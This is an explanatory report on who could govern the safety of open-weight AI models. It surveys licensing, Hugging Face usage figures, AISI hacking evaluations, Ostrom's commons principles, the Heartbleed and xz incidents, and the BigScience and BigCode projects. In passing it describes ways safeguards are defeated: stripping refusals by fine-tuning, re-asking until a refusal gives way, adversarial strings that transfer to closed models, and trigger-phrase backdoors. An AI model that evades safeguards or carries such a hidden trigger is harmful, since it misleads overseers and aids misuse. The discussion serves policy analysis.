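# Can Developers, Ethicists and Users Jointly Govern the Safety of Open AI Models?

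## What are open AI models, and what would governing their safety involve?

An open AI model is one that anyone can download, run on their own computers and change. It consists mainly of a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on text, images or other data. A program computes the output from the weights and whatever a person types in, so the weights determine what the model does. The main GPT and Claude models are closed because their American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. The Chinese company Alibaba posts the weights of many of its Qwen models on a public website, and a person who has downloaded them can run the models without an account or anything else from Alibaba.

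The company that runs a closed model is clearly in charge of its safety, but no one has that role for an open model. An open model's safety depends on the company that trained it, the websites that distribute it, and the people who modify and use it. Governing its safety jointly would require this large, scattered group, along with the people who study AI's harms, to agree on safety rules and enforce them.

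### Open weights and open source

Most downloadable AI models are only open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the weights but kept back much of the rest, though people often call them all "open source". Open source AI comes with enough information for outsiders to study the system and rebuild it. The best-known test is the Open Source AI Definition 1.0 from the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has long maintained the definition of open source software. A system passes if everyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The initiative's members and critics still dispute how it wrote the AI definition.

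Those freedoms are of little use without the materials, so the definition also requires the developer to publish the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must list any public or purchasable datasets and say where to get them, but need not release the data itself. The organisation argues in the notes to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that training data is not the equivalent of source code, because practitioners do not necessarily use it when they modify a trained model.

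*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released its language model GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, modify, sell and redistribute the model as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. Despite this permissive licence, GLM-5.2 is open-weight rather than open source, because Z.ai did not release the training data or code. Olmo, from the American research institute Ai2, is open source AI. *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) describes a study in which researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. They could do this because Ai2 had published the full dataset and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

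Lambert, who helped build Olmo, puts Nvidia's Nemotron models in a middle ground, since Nvidia releases much but not all of their training data. Full openness is rare among the prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for. It is not quite clear which standard Mozilla applied, because it printed the initiative's older ten-point definition for software beside that count. Still, "open" in everyday use nearly always means open-weight.

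This difference can both help and hinder safety. A researcher who has the data and the code can try to trace a dangerous ability back to the documents the model learned it from, while a researcher with only the weights can probe the finished model and guess. But an open-source licence must allow use "for any purpose", so it can't forbid harmful ones. A developer who wants to ban malware-writing in the licence has to give up the name "open source", and some do. Lambert lists Meta's Llama among the models with such restrictions and does not count their licences as open source.

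### How many there are, and who makes them

Most open models pass through one website, Hugging Face, where people upload, find and download them. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the site in September 2026. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), counted more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 200,000 companies. Users created about 2 million new repositories (folders that each hold a model, a dataset or an application) in the first ten months of 2026, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's own autumn survey by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created roughly one in seven new repositories, so a community governing open models would have to coordinate some contributors that are not people.

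Few of these models are widely used. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 that cites Hugging Face's summer survey, 85.6% of the models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, and 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The site had 2.96 million model repositories at the time, so that 1.5% is about 44,000. Checking the models people actually use would therefore be a large but not impossible job. It would offer less protection against harms that require only a single download, because a rarely used model could cause them too.

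The leading developers are mostly Chinese. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models, using downloads, derivative models and other measures, and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, against 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's during 2026, though the figures may not all have been counted the same way. Other frequently mentioned Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Z.ai, which makes the GLM series, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi.

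American developers also build on this work. In the first seven months of 2026, most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters were Chinese models that had been fine-tuned, compressed, converted to another format or adapted to particular chips, 华尔街见闻 reported. A safety choice that Alibaba or Moonshot makes in training can therefore carry over into a product with an American label. Nobody knows exactly how far such choices spread. 凤凰网 reported more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, while Alibaba told Fortune in August that there were over 300,000.

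### From training to use

A model goes through several stages before it reaches a user, and the person who can make a safety decision changes along the way.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, which gives it most of its knowledge and ability. The main safety decision is what to put into the collection. For instance, a developer could leave out detailed material on making pathogens and hope that the model never learns it. The people who supply the data sometimes have a say too. Mozilla mentions a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence written to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them.

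In post-training, the developer trains the model further on example answers and graded attempts so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. The model also learns to refuse some requests, such as one for help breaking into a network. Developers usually test the model for dangerous abilities around this point and may invite outsiders to test it too, but the developer still makes the decision.

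Release is the developer's last chance to make decisions that apply to every copy of the model. The developer decides whether to publish the weights, under which licence and with what documentation. It can also release the model in stages. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October 2026 and published the weights in November. Before it published the weights, it could still have watched for misuse, corrected the model or withdrawn it.

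The next stage is hosting, which involves two kinds of business. A hosting site such as Hugging Face distributes the files. Its staff can refuse a model, put a warning on it, require people to identify themselves before downloading it, or take it down. Other companies run open models on their own servers and sell access. They can log their customers' requests, filter answers and ban accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Open models get a good deal of use this way. Mozilla found that open-weight models made up eight of the top ten by volume in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models.

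Anyone who has the weights can then fine-tune them, which means training the model a little more on new examples, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A hospital might do this to teach a model its terminology, while someone else might do it to remove the model's refusals. Both are making safety decisions, even if they don't see it that way, because fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken safeguards. When they upload the result, others can host and modify it again.

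Finally, an application builder puts the model into a product, like a tutoring program or a coding assistant, and decides who may have an account, which filters to add and what the model can access, such as files, a web browser or a bank account. The user decides what to ask and whether to act on the answer. The developer of a closed model can oversee all of this, but one person at home can host an open model, modify it, build an application with it and use it without anyone else knowing.

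### What release makes permanent

Any plan to govern open models must account for the fact that nobody can recall a downloaded copy and that anyone who holds the weights can alter or remove the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access, which the developer permanently loses at release. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but people who hold them can often reverse it easily, and researchers have had only partial success in making safeguards last. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, mainly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

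This matters more because open models are not far behind closed ones. AISI estimates that they trail by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks, from ones that a technically minded novice could do to ones that need an expert, and on simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the best-known network, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and the networks had no human defenders. AISI also thinks it may have slightly underrated the open models, since its staff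 made no special effort to get the best out of them.

Newer figures mostly agree. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a separate index from the research group Epoch AI and ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores behind that October estimate come from only a few tests. The gap looks smaller on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the count was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. Raschka points out that the labs may have had unreleased models at that level earlier, so these numbers are a minimum. They are also averages over many skills.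 On a test of scientific work cited by 凤凰网, the closed GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the other open models scored under 10%.

The danger from open models can grow even while their gap with closed models holds steady, because both kinds keep improving. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new and better-defended simulated networks. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the hacking ability of models anyone can download had risen. It regards the gap as advance notice, because a dangerous ability appears first behind a company's controls and defenders then have some months to prepare before it appears without those controls. Anyone who wants to write rules for open models has the same amount of time.

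### The people and the tasks

"Developers" are the companies and institutes that train models from scratch, along with the far larger number of people who modify models and build applications on them. "Ethicists" loosely means people who study how models affect people and how to prevent harm, including academics, staff of civil society groups, safety testers, and sometimes the developers' own employees. "Users" range from a company with thousands of staff using an open model to a teenager running one on a good graphics card.

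Developers, ethicists and users do not include people harmed by models they never use. Someone can use an open image model to make a fake sexual image of a classmate, or an open language model to help break into a hospital's computers. The classmate and the hospital's patients took no part in any community that discussed the rules, accepted no licence, and may never learn which model was involved. A scheme that satisfies every developer, ethicist and user could still fail them, so any account of who governs open models, and for whom, should include them.

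Governing the safety of these models involves several tasks. Suppose a community wants a single modest rule that anyone who publishes a derivative model must make sure it still refuses requests for malware, as the original did.

Governing the safety of open AI models requires someone to write the rules. That involves deciding what counts as malware, given that security professionals write attack code for legitimate reasons, and who gets a vote.

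Somebody then has to check compliance. A hosting site could run a standard set of requests against each popular derivative, which is feasible for 44,000 repositories and much harder for 3 million. The site cannot inspect copies on private machines.

Punishing someone for breaking a rule requires some power over them. A site can delete the model and close the account, and the original developer can sue if its licence contained the rule, although Lambert notes that courts have not yet tested many of these licence terms. But an anonymous modifier can upload the file elsewhere the same day.

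Repairing harm is a separate task from punishing those responsible. The hospital needs its computers restored and its patients may be owed money, but a community of volunteers has no fund for either. The most natural remedy for a dangerous product is to recall it, which is impossible once a model's weights have been released.

The last job is to revise the rules as models and attacks change. A developer can attach new terms to its next model, but copies of the old one stay in circulation with the old terms and the old weights. The first three generations of Google's Gemma models came with use restrictions and a clause under which Google may restrict use remotely, as Lambert records. Google then loosened its terms by releasing Gemma 4 under a standard permissive licence. A developer that instead tightened its terms could bind only the people who chose to download the new model.

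## Why might a broad community govern open models well?

The argument for community governance combines four claims. Knowledge of AI's harms is spread across many people, and no single company has all of it. Open models let those people test for the harms they know about. The people a model affects deserve a say in its rules. And people are more likely to follow rules they helped write.

These claims need different kinds of support. The first two are about finding dangers, and open source software has a long record to check them against. The claim about deserving a say is a moral one. Researchers have studied the claim about obedience for decades, mostly among people who share fisheries, forests and irrigation canals.

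### Who makes the argument

A company's safety team knows its model well but knows much less about the places where people will use it. A nurse, a fraud investigator or a speaker of a minority language may recognise a harmful answer that passes every test the team wrote. Pistilli and Kaffee take this view in Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025). When only a few organisations write the rules, they argue, "blind spots become systemic". They were responding to OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that checks messages against whatever safety policy a developer gives it. They welcomed the tool but pointed out that OpenAI had not published the policies and examples behind its own safety systems.

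Knowing about a harm is of limited use to people who can't examine the model. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, argued that AI could repeat the success of open source software if developers followed clear principles for responsible release. They concluded that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks, both for the models of the time and for much more capable ones, although they counted it as a drawback that a release can't be undone.

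Pistilli also makes the moral claim, and Hugging Face's *Preserving Agency* asks developers to treat users as partners in designing safeguards. The moral claim could be right even if participation made models no safer, so evidence about software bugs can't refute it. But it may extend further than its supporters intend, because if being affected earns someone a say, the classmate shown in a fake sexual image has a stronger claim to one than most users.

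The evidence on obedience comes mainly from Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who won a Nobel prize in economics for studying how people manage shared resources. Her *Beyond Markets and States* (2009) reports that letting participants in laboratory games talk to each other reduced overuse, which standard game theory does not predict. Her chapter in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) describes a study of 130 forests in a dozen countries. Local people with a recognised right to harvest were more likely to monitor each other's harvesting, and the forests were in better condition where they did. The study is more about rights to harvest than rights to write rules, so it supports the claim only indirectly.

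### Do many eyes find faults?

Open source programmers have a saying from the programmer Eric Raymond, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which means that a fault that baffles one programmer will be obvious to another. If the code is public, the right person can find the fault and propose a repair, and the project can send the repair to everyone. However, Datamation's *does heartbleed disprove open source is safer* cites Robert Glass, who wrote a book on common fallacies in software engineering and denied that the number of reviewers correlates with the number of bugs reported.

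The best-known counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, software that much of the internet uses to encrypt connections. To keep a connection alive, one computer sends a short "heartbeat" message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back about 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to the message in the server's memory. The returned data was random and could be useless, but Communications of the ACM reported that researchers also extracted servers' secret keys this way, and that one researcher needed only 100,000 requests.

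The faulty OpenSSL code was public for about two years before the flaw was announced in April 2014. The Register (2014) suggested that perhaps only two people had studied it: Robin Seggelmann, who wrote it, and Stephen Henson, who approved it. OpenSSL had more than 400,000 lines of code and one full-time developer. The foundation that supported the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and got most of its income from consulting. Its co-founder Steve Marquess told Communications of the ACM that visible code doesn't help if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it.

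Openness was more useful once people knew about the flaw. Outside specialists published detailed analyses within a day or two, and programmers from another project, OpenBSD, copied the code and began to clean it up. According to OpenForum Europe's *more than a year after heartbleed has anything changed*, 19 companies committed almost $4 million to critical open source projects, and some of that money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. So the saying may well be true, but it depends on enough people examining the code, and somebody may have to pay them.

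The 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression tool that is part of most Linux systems, was deliberate. Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan became a trusted contributor, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to share control. In February 2024 Jia Tan added hidden code that would let the holder of a secret key take over affected machines through SSH, the standard tool for logging in remotely.

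Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test system were using too much processor time and that failed logins were taking 0.8 seconds instead of the normal 0.3. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, which he reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Someone who read only the project's public code would probably have missed the attack, because one essential line appeared only in the packaged release files and most of the malicious code was disguised as test data.

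Both sides of the argument can use this story. Freund was not a security researcher and did not work on xz, yet he could trace an odd delay to other people's code and publish what he found. Other programmers helped to isolate the malicious part and wrote a script to detect it, and most Linux distributors had not yet sent the affected versions to ordinary users. But the attacker got in because the project welcomed contributions from strangers, no reviewer caught the backdoor, and its discovery depended on one person's curiosity about a half-second delay. Old copies also survived, and in August 2025 the security company Binarly found the backdoor in at least 35 ready-made Linux images on a public download site.

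### Reading weights and reading code

A programmer can point to the place in the old OpenSSL code where it fails to check the length, but no single one of a model's billions of weights is the rule "refuse to write malware", because the model's behaviour comes from all of them together. Jia Tan had to hide instructions in code, whereas a developer could train a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in its input without leaving any instructions to find.

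Outsiders therefore study a model mainly through its behaviour, which is also how Freund came across the backdoor. They can send it thousands of requests, fine-tune it to see which abilities appear, or alter its internal calculations and watch what changes. The last two usually require the weights. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) oppose releasing some models, but they think open release helps little with simple bugs and most with complicated safety problems, including behaviours that appear only after somebody modifies the model.

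It is hard to tell how much a crowd of testers adds in practice. Seger and colleagues describe an early OpenAI trial that offered prizes for reports of safety failures in ChatGPT. People sent in more than 1,500 reports, but OpenAI said the reports revealed little that its own testers had not already noticed. The participants could only type requests, so the trial doesn't show what they would have found with access to the model's weights.

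Another problem, as with OpenSSL, is that people may not be examining what is open to them. In June 2024, Hugging Face's *Reports on the Hub* (2024) counted 565 public reports of ethical, legal and other non-technical problems across 774,384 models and datasets, or about one for every 1,400. Most of these models and datasets may have been fine, but it seems at least as likely that nobody had examined them.

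Fixing a fault in a model is harder still. A software patch usually removes the flaw completely and often installs itself. A model's developer may not know what in the weights causes a behaviour, so the usual remedy is more training, which may only partly work. Users may not want the update either, because it often removes an ability, whereas a patch for OpenSSL protects the person who installs it. Seger and colleagues give the example of someone who makes nude art with an image generator and so has a reason to keep the old version.

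Seger and colleagues draw on work by Shevlane and Dafoe, who asked when publishing a technology helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing tends to help defenders more if attackers could have found the weakness anyway, if many people will work on a solution, and if the solution is effective and spreads easily. Ordinary software often meets these conditions. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that increasingly capable AI models would not. Seger and colleagues agree, but warn that the balance will vary from model to model.

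### Ostrom's eight principles

Even a community that found every fault would still have to get people to act on its findings. Many economists once thought that groups could not do this without help. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to everyone, where each herder gains the full value of an extra animal but all the herders share the damage to the grass, so they keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. The usual conclusion was that somebody had to own the pasture or a government had to control it.

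Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) showed that this was too pessimistic. Farmers, fishers and villagers in many countries had managed shared resources under their own rules, sometimes for centuries. Ostrom found no specific rules that the successful groups had in common, but did find more general similarities, and set these out as eight design principles. A later review of 33 studies, which Ostrom describes in the Ingram and Hong volume, found that 24 moderately or strongly supported the principles and five counted against them.

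Clear boundaries come first. People cooperate more easily when they know what they are sharing and with whom, and can keep strangers out. Open models lack such boundaries by design, since an open-source licence lets anyone use them. Restricting access to a chosen group may not last. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked to the public a week later.

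People should also benefit in proportion to what they contribute, because members who see others taking a lot and giving little tend to stop following the rules. Open models mostly don't meet this condition. A company can build a profitable product on Qwen and contribute nothing. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's principles to AI and argues that the organisations with the most resources use shared models and tools the most and do the least to maintain them.

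The third principle is that most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Developers of open models usually choose the training, the safeguards and the licence on their own. BigScience, an open collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, is the best-known exception. Users can leave the common rules behind by changing their own copies of a model, but this gives them no say in what those rules are.

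Somebody must also monitor what people do, and the monitors should be users or answer to them. Open models meet this principle on hosting sites and hardly anywhere else. In the reports about models that Hugging Face counted, 96% of participants had no affiliation with the company. Nobody can monitor a copy on a private computer. Garrido-Merchán rates monitoring of models more highly because of model cards and a published index of developers' transparency. But these cover what developers disclose and little of what users do, and the ratings are one researcher's judgement.

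The fifth principle is graduated sanctions. Ostrom was surprised to find that the first penalty in many lasting communities was tiny, because the economics of crime implied that a penalty must outweigh the offender's gain. Offenders learned from the small penalty that others had noticed, and everyone else was reassured that somebody was checking. Something similar happens on Hugging Face. When a member pointed out that an upload needed the label for content unsuitable for some audiences, the uploader answered, "Sorry, added". The site also has harsher penalties, but they work only on the site itself. Garrido-Merchán considers sanctions one of the least developed parts of community governance throughout AI.

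Members also need a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. Hugging Face's discussion pages provide one, and community members closed most of the reports there without help from staff. But the pages only work for people who have an account and know which model caused the trouble, which leaves out many of those harmed.

Open models come closest to meeting the seventh principle, that governments respect people's right to organise. Foundations and licences already have legal standing. Eiras and colleagues noted in 2024 that the European Union's AI Act mainly asked developers of open general-purpose models to be transparent, with further duties if their models pose a "systemic risk".

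The last principle is that large resources need small groups nested within bigger ones. Farmers on one irrigation channel may share its water under their own rules, while a larger body divides the water between channels. In AI, individual projects are part of hosting sites, and foundations and standards bodies connect some of them. But no community body can make rival hosting sites follow the same rules.

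Open models thus meet one of Ostrom's principles fairly well, four in part and three hardly at all. Those three come first on her list, and the others depend on them to some extent. For example, it is hard to monitor or punish members when it is unclear who the members are.

### Why a model is not a fishery

Meeting all eight principles might still not be enough, because one person's use of a model doesn't leave less for others. A fisher who takes more than the agreed share leaves fewer fish for the neighbours, so they have a reason to watch and complain. Someone who writes fraudulent emails with Qwen harms the recipients but takes nothing from Qwen's other users, so those users lack that reason.

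Garrido-Merchán answers that shared information still depends on people to document, host and maintain it, and their labor can run out. This fits OpenSSL well, since its users relied on a few overworked people and did little to support them. But it explains neglect much better than misuse, such as a criminal using a downloaded model to attack a hospital, because a shortage of volunteers doesn't cause such attacks.

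In a fishery, the people who fish are largely the same people overfishing hurts, so letting them make the rules protects most of those concerned. But the users of an open model could hold fair votes, follow the results, and still choose rules that suit them at the expense of everyone else.

Users of open models all depend on public tolerance, which misuse could exhaust. A serious attack involving one open model might lead governments to restrict all open models. This risk gives developers and hosting sites a reason to police their own community. Individual users have much less reason to do so, and criminals probably have none.

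A mild first penalty is riskier for open models than it was for Ostrom's communities. One person's overuse in one season would rarely destroy the communities' resource, but someone trying to make a pathogen with a model's help might need to succeed only once. Open-model users are also mostly strangers to each other. In the laboratory experiments that Ostrom describes in the Ingram and Hong volume, people overharvested when they decided anonymously and could not communicate, but not when they could talk face to face. Most people who download a model are closer to the anonymous group.

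### The case against leaving it to a community

Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that some models would soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, such as those that could help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Safeguards would offer little protection after release, since deleting a single line of code had switched off the safety filter of the image model Stable Diffusion. Fine-tuning can even make a model more dangerous than it was before its safety training. Misuse is also cheap. They estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, while answering a 750-word prompt cost six cents at most.

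They thought the models of 2023 probably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. Open models have improved greatly since, and AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that, at least for hacking, the warning now applies to models people already have.

A loose community is poorly placed to decide whether to release such a model. Keeping it private requires everyone who holds the weights to agree, and any one of them can publish it even if almost everyone else is careful. The community would also have to decide before the release, when most of its members can't access the model to test it. Seger and colleagues therefore want developers to assess the risks first and governments to use liability, licensing or fines to enforce safety measures where the stakes are high. To allow outside scrutiny, they would release models in stages or give vetted researchers private access.

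Defenders of openness reply that closed developers fail too, and that outsiders have more trouble noticing when they do. Hugging Face argues that protections a company designs in private fail in ways that users "cannot see, contest, or repair". Pistilli and Kaffee give no examples of this, but Seger and colleagues describe one. Researchers used the weights of open models to find strings of characters that made a model ignore its safeguards, and the strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Open weights helped reveal that the closed models' safeguards were weaker than they seemed, but an attacker could have used the same method.

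Eiras and colleagues would regulate harmful uses of open models, leave their development largely alone, and not hold developers liable for other people's misuse. That approach depends on catching the person responsible, which is difficult when the model runs on a private machine. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* accepts that openness brings in more perspectives but reduces control over risk.

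The reply is a convincing argument for inspecting closed companies, but a less convincing one for publishing weights, because independent testers can examine a model that the public can't download. The testers have to be independent because, as Seger and colleagues admit, a developer free to choose its own auditor may choose a lenient one. Seger and colleagues also recommend that open-source communities work with developers and standards bodies on detailed rules for which parts of a model to release and when.

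## What happened when communities built a model and wrote its rules?

BigScience was the largest attempt to let a wider community write the rules for an open model. Between May 2021 and July 2022, more than 1,000 volunteers joined the project to build BLOOM, and they also wrote its ethical principles and licence. A follow-up project, BigCode, made models that write computer code and had more direction from its leaders.

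Most published accounts of the two projects come from people who helped run them. Many worked for Hugging Face, which organised BigScience and jointly led BigCode. They are fairly frank about what went wrong, but they are describing their own work.

### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the two French organisations behind Jean Zay, a national supercomputer with nearly 2,700 graphics processors. At the time, companies were training most very large language models in private. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues recall in *BigScience* (2022) that neither outside researchers nor the people the models might hurt had any oversight. GENCI, one of the French organisations, granted the project computing time, which covered the most expensive part of the work. The grant also set a deadline, because the volunteers had to have their training data ready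 when the machine was free.

Over 1,200 people registered. Akiki and colleagues found direct contributions to the released model, data or software from only 365 of them, although that count might omit someone who spent months arguing about ethics. The volunteers divided themselves into ten working groups, and eventually 30, on subjects from engineering to law. A much smaller team could have trained the model, but most of the working groups existed because the organisers also wanted to settle questions about data, bias and misuse before releasing it.

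The ethical charter began as a shared document. After months of meetings, the participants agreed on five values, which Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, list as inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. The drafters didn't rank these or insist on a single definition of each. They borrowed the Confucian idea of harmony, which lets values coexist even when they conflict. More people took part once there was a draft to criticise, and the project adopted the latest version through a questionnaire. Akiki and colleagues admit that the questionnaire left less room for discussion, but it reached people who had no time for the meetings.

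Values as broad as these don't settle much, because two people can both believe in openness and responsibility and still disagree about whether to ban a particular use. BigScience acknowledged in its charter that it could not predict every use of its work, and added that "we defer to our license and model card". *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) explains how the three documents were meant to fit together. The charter expresses what the group cares about, but it is hard to enforce without the other two. The licence turns some of those values into legal terms, and the model card describes what the model can do and where it fails.

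The group first considered a licence that banned commercial use. According to Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) in *Social Context of LLMs*, it dropped the idea because nobody could say exactly what counted as commercial, and because whether a user made money often had less to do with the risk of harm than other features of the use. The group instead wrote a use-restricted licence, which lets anyone use BLOOM except for a list of forbidden purposes. The list drew on the misuses in the model card, the participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the draft of the EU's AI Act. About 30 legal scholars had also spent a week studying how the laws of nine jurisdictions applied to the project's questions.

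ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of licences, dates BigScience's licence to 19 May 2022 and lists the licensor as "the participants of BigScience". This is unusual because BigScience never became a legal entity. Setting one up would have taken too long, and some volunteers would have needed their employers' formal approval to join. It is unclear which of the more than 1,000 participants would take a violator to court.

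BigScience asked the public for comments only after it had written the licence. Jernite opened a thread for them, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, where one researcher objected to a clause that requires users to disclose that a text is machine-generated. The researcher worked on hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, which could help people evade censorship, and the method fails if a label draws attention to the text. A member of BigScience promised to discuss the point with the others. But the objection linked to a paper from November 2022, so it was posted months after the workshop that wrote the clause had ended.

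### How BigScience settled disputes

BigScience made decisions by consensus, which it distinguished from unanimity. Participants discussed each issue until they had dealt with every major objection, even if some would still have preferred another outcome. Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis report that "in a few cases" participants gave up on consensus and asked a core organiser to decide.

Other accounts give Hugging Face a larger role. Akiki and colleagues say that when a deadline approached and the volunteers were stuck, the company often assigned its own resources to the problem, and they doubt that the project would have achieved as much without that help. Linåker, Ding and colleagues (2025) report in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* that between 12 and 45 people worked on BigScience full-time, that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators,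 and that the company's chief scientific officer had the final say. The accounts are largely compatible. The company could overrule the volunteers but may seldom have needed to, because its staff took part in most of the working groups.

The deadline also affected the safety work directly. Ideally, the volunteers would have agreed on rules for handling data, then looked for data that met them, then prepared and analysed it. The computing schedule forced them to do much of this at the same time, with mixed success.

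A member of EleutherAI, another volunteer group, told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience "was done by committee" and that this was a poor way to run research. A rival's opinion needs some caution, but BigScience's own members had a similar complaint. When a survey at the end of the project asked what should be done differently, most of those who answered wanted somewhat more steering, an earlier chance to join and more funding. Almost 70% said they would join a follow-up project. Only 24 people replied to the survey, though, and those who had drifted away were presumably less likely to reply.

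### BigCode and other people's code

BigCode began in September 2022 under Hugging Face and ServiceNow, an American business software company. Its organisers published *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), which describes how the project made decisions, who paid for it and how it treated data. According to the card, working groups and task forces handled the technical questions. Disputes that a group couldn't resolve went to its leader and, as a last resort, to a steering committee led by one person from each company.

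By May 2023 the project had 675 participants. They needed a professional research background and time to contribute, so a hobbyist who only used coding models would not normally have qualified. The two companies contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees, and Hughes and colleagues estimate that the volunteers put in at least as much time.

One group of outsiders, the programmers whose code BigCode used, did get some power over the project. BigCode trained its models on The Stack, a huge collection of code from GitHub, where programmers store and share their projects. At first it took only code with a permissive licence, which allows almost any reuse. But many programmers had chosen their licences before anyone trained language models on code. BigCode did not want to treat an old licence as full consent, so it let programmers withdraw their code.

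The first version of this process was clumsy. *The Stack* (2022) describes how a programmer had to fill in a form, wait for an invitation to a private page and post a request there. BigCode then built a tool called "Am I in The Stack", which let programmers enter their GitHub username, see which of their repositories were in the dataset and ask for these to be removed in two clicks. The request had to come from the matching GitHub account, so nobody could withdraw someone else's work.

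BigCode did publish the numbers, and they are small:

| Model | Who had withdrawn | What BigCode removed |
|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (December 2022) | 9 people | 138 repositories |
| StarCoder (May 2023) | 44 people | Their repositories (no count given) |
| StarCoder2 (February 2024) | 91 users and organisations | 1,561 repositories, with 22,066 files |

According to *SantaCoder* (2023), the nine people in the first row asked BigCode to remove 299 repositories, but 161 of these were not in the dataset because they lacked a permissive licence. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) report that for StarCoder2 they removed more than twice as many files for suspected malware as for withdrawals. Even the suspected malware made up only 0.009% of the files they scanned.

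The numbers may be low because most programmers didn't mind, or because most had never heard of The Stack. BigCode ran interviews and workshops with 50 people, and none of those interviewed wanted to withdraw their code. But it found the participants through organisations and events like the Alan Turing Institute and Mozilla's annual festival, where people tend to be friendly to open projects. Some of those who did withdraw said that BigCode should have asked first, or that using their code without payment was unfair. An opt-in rule would have suited them better, though it would probably have left BigCode with very little code.

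Opting out also did not guarantee that a programmer's code was kept out of the model. A permissive licence lets anyone copy the code into another repository, and *StarCoder* (2023) notes that such copies are difficult to eliminate when the owner opts out. There is no established way to remove particular information from a trained model's weights, so a programmer who opted out after training could affect only later models.

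BigCode later weakened its consent rule. For the second version of The Stack, Lozhkov and colleagues added code that had no licence. Under American copyright law, as Pistilli and colleagues point out, the owner of such code keeps the right to authorise copying by default, although the fair use exception may apply. Lozhkov and colleagues left out code under "copyleft" licences, which require people who share modified versions to do so on the same terms, partly because they were unsure how that community felt about AI training. Programmers whose code had no licence were given no such exclusion and had to discover the tool and opt out.

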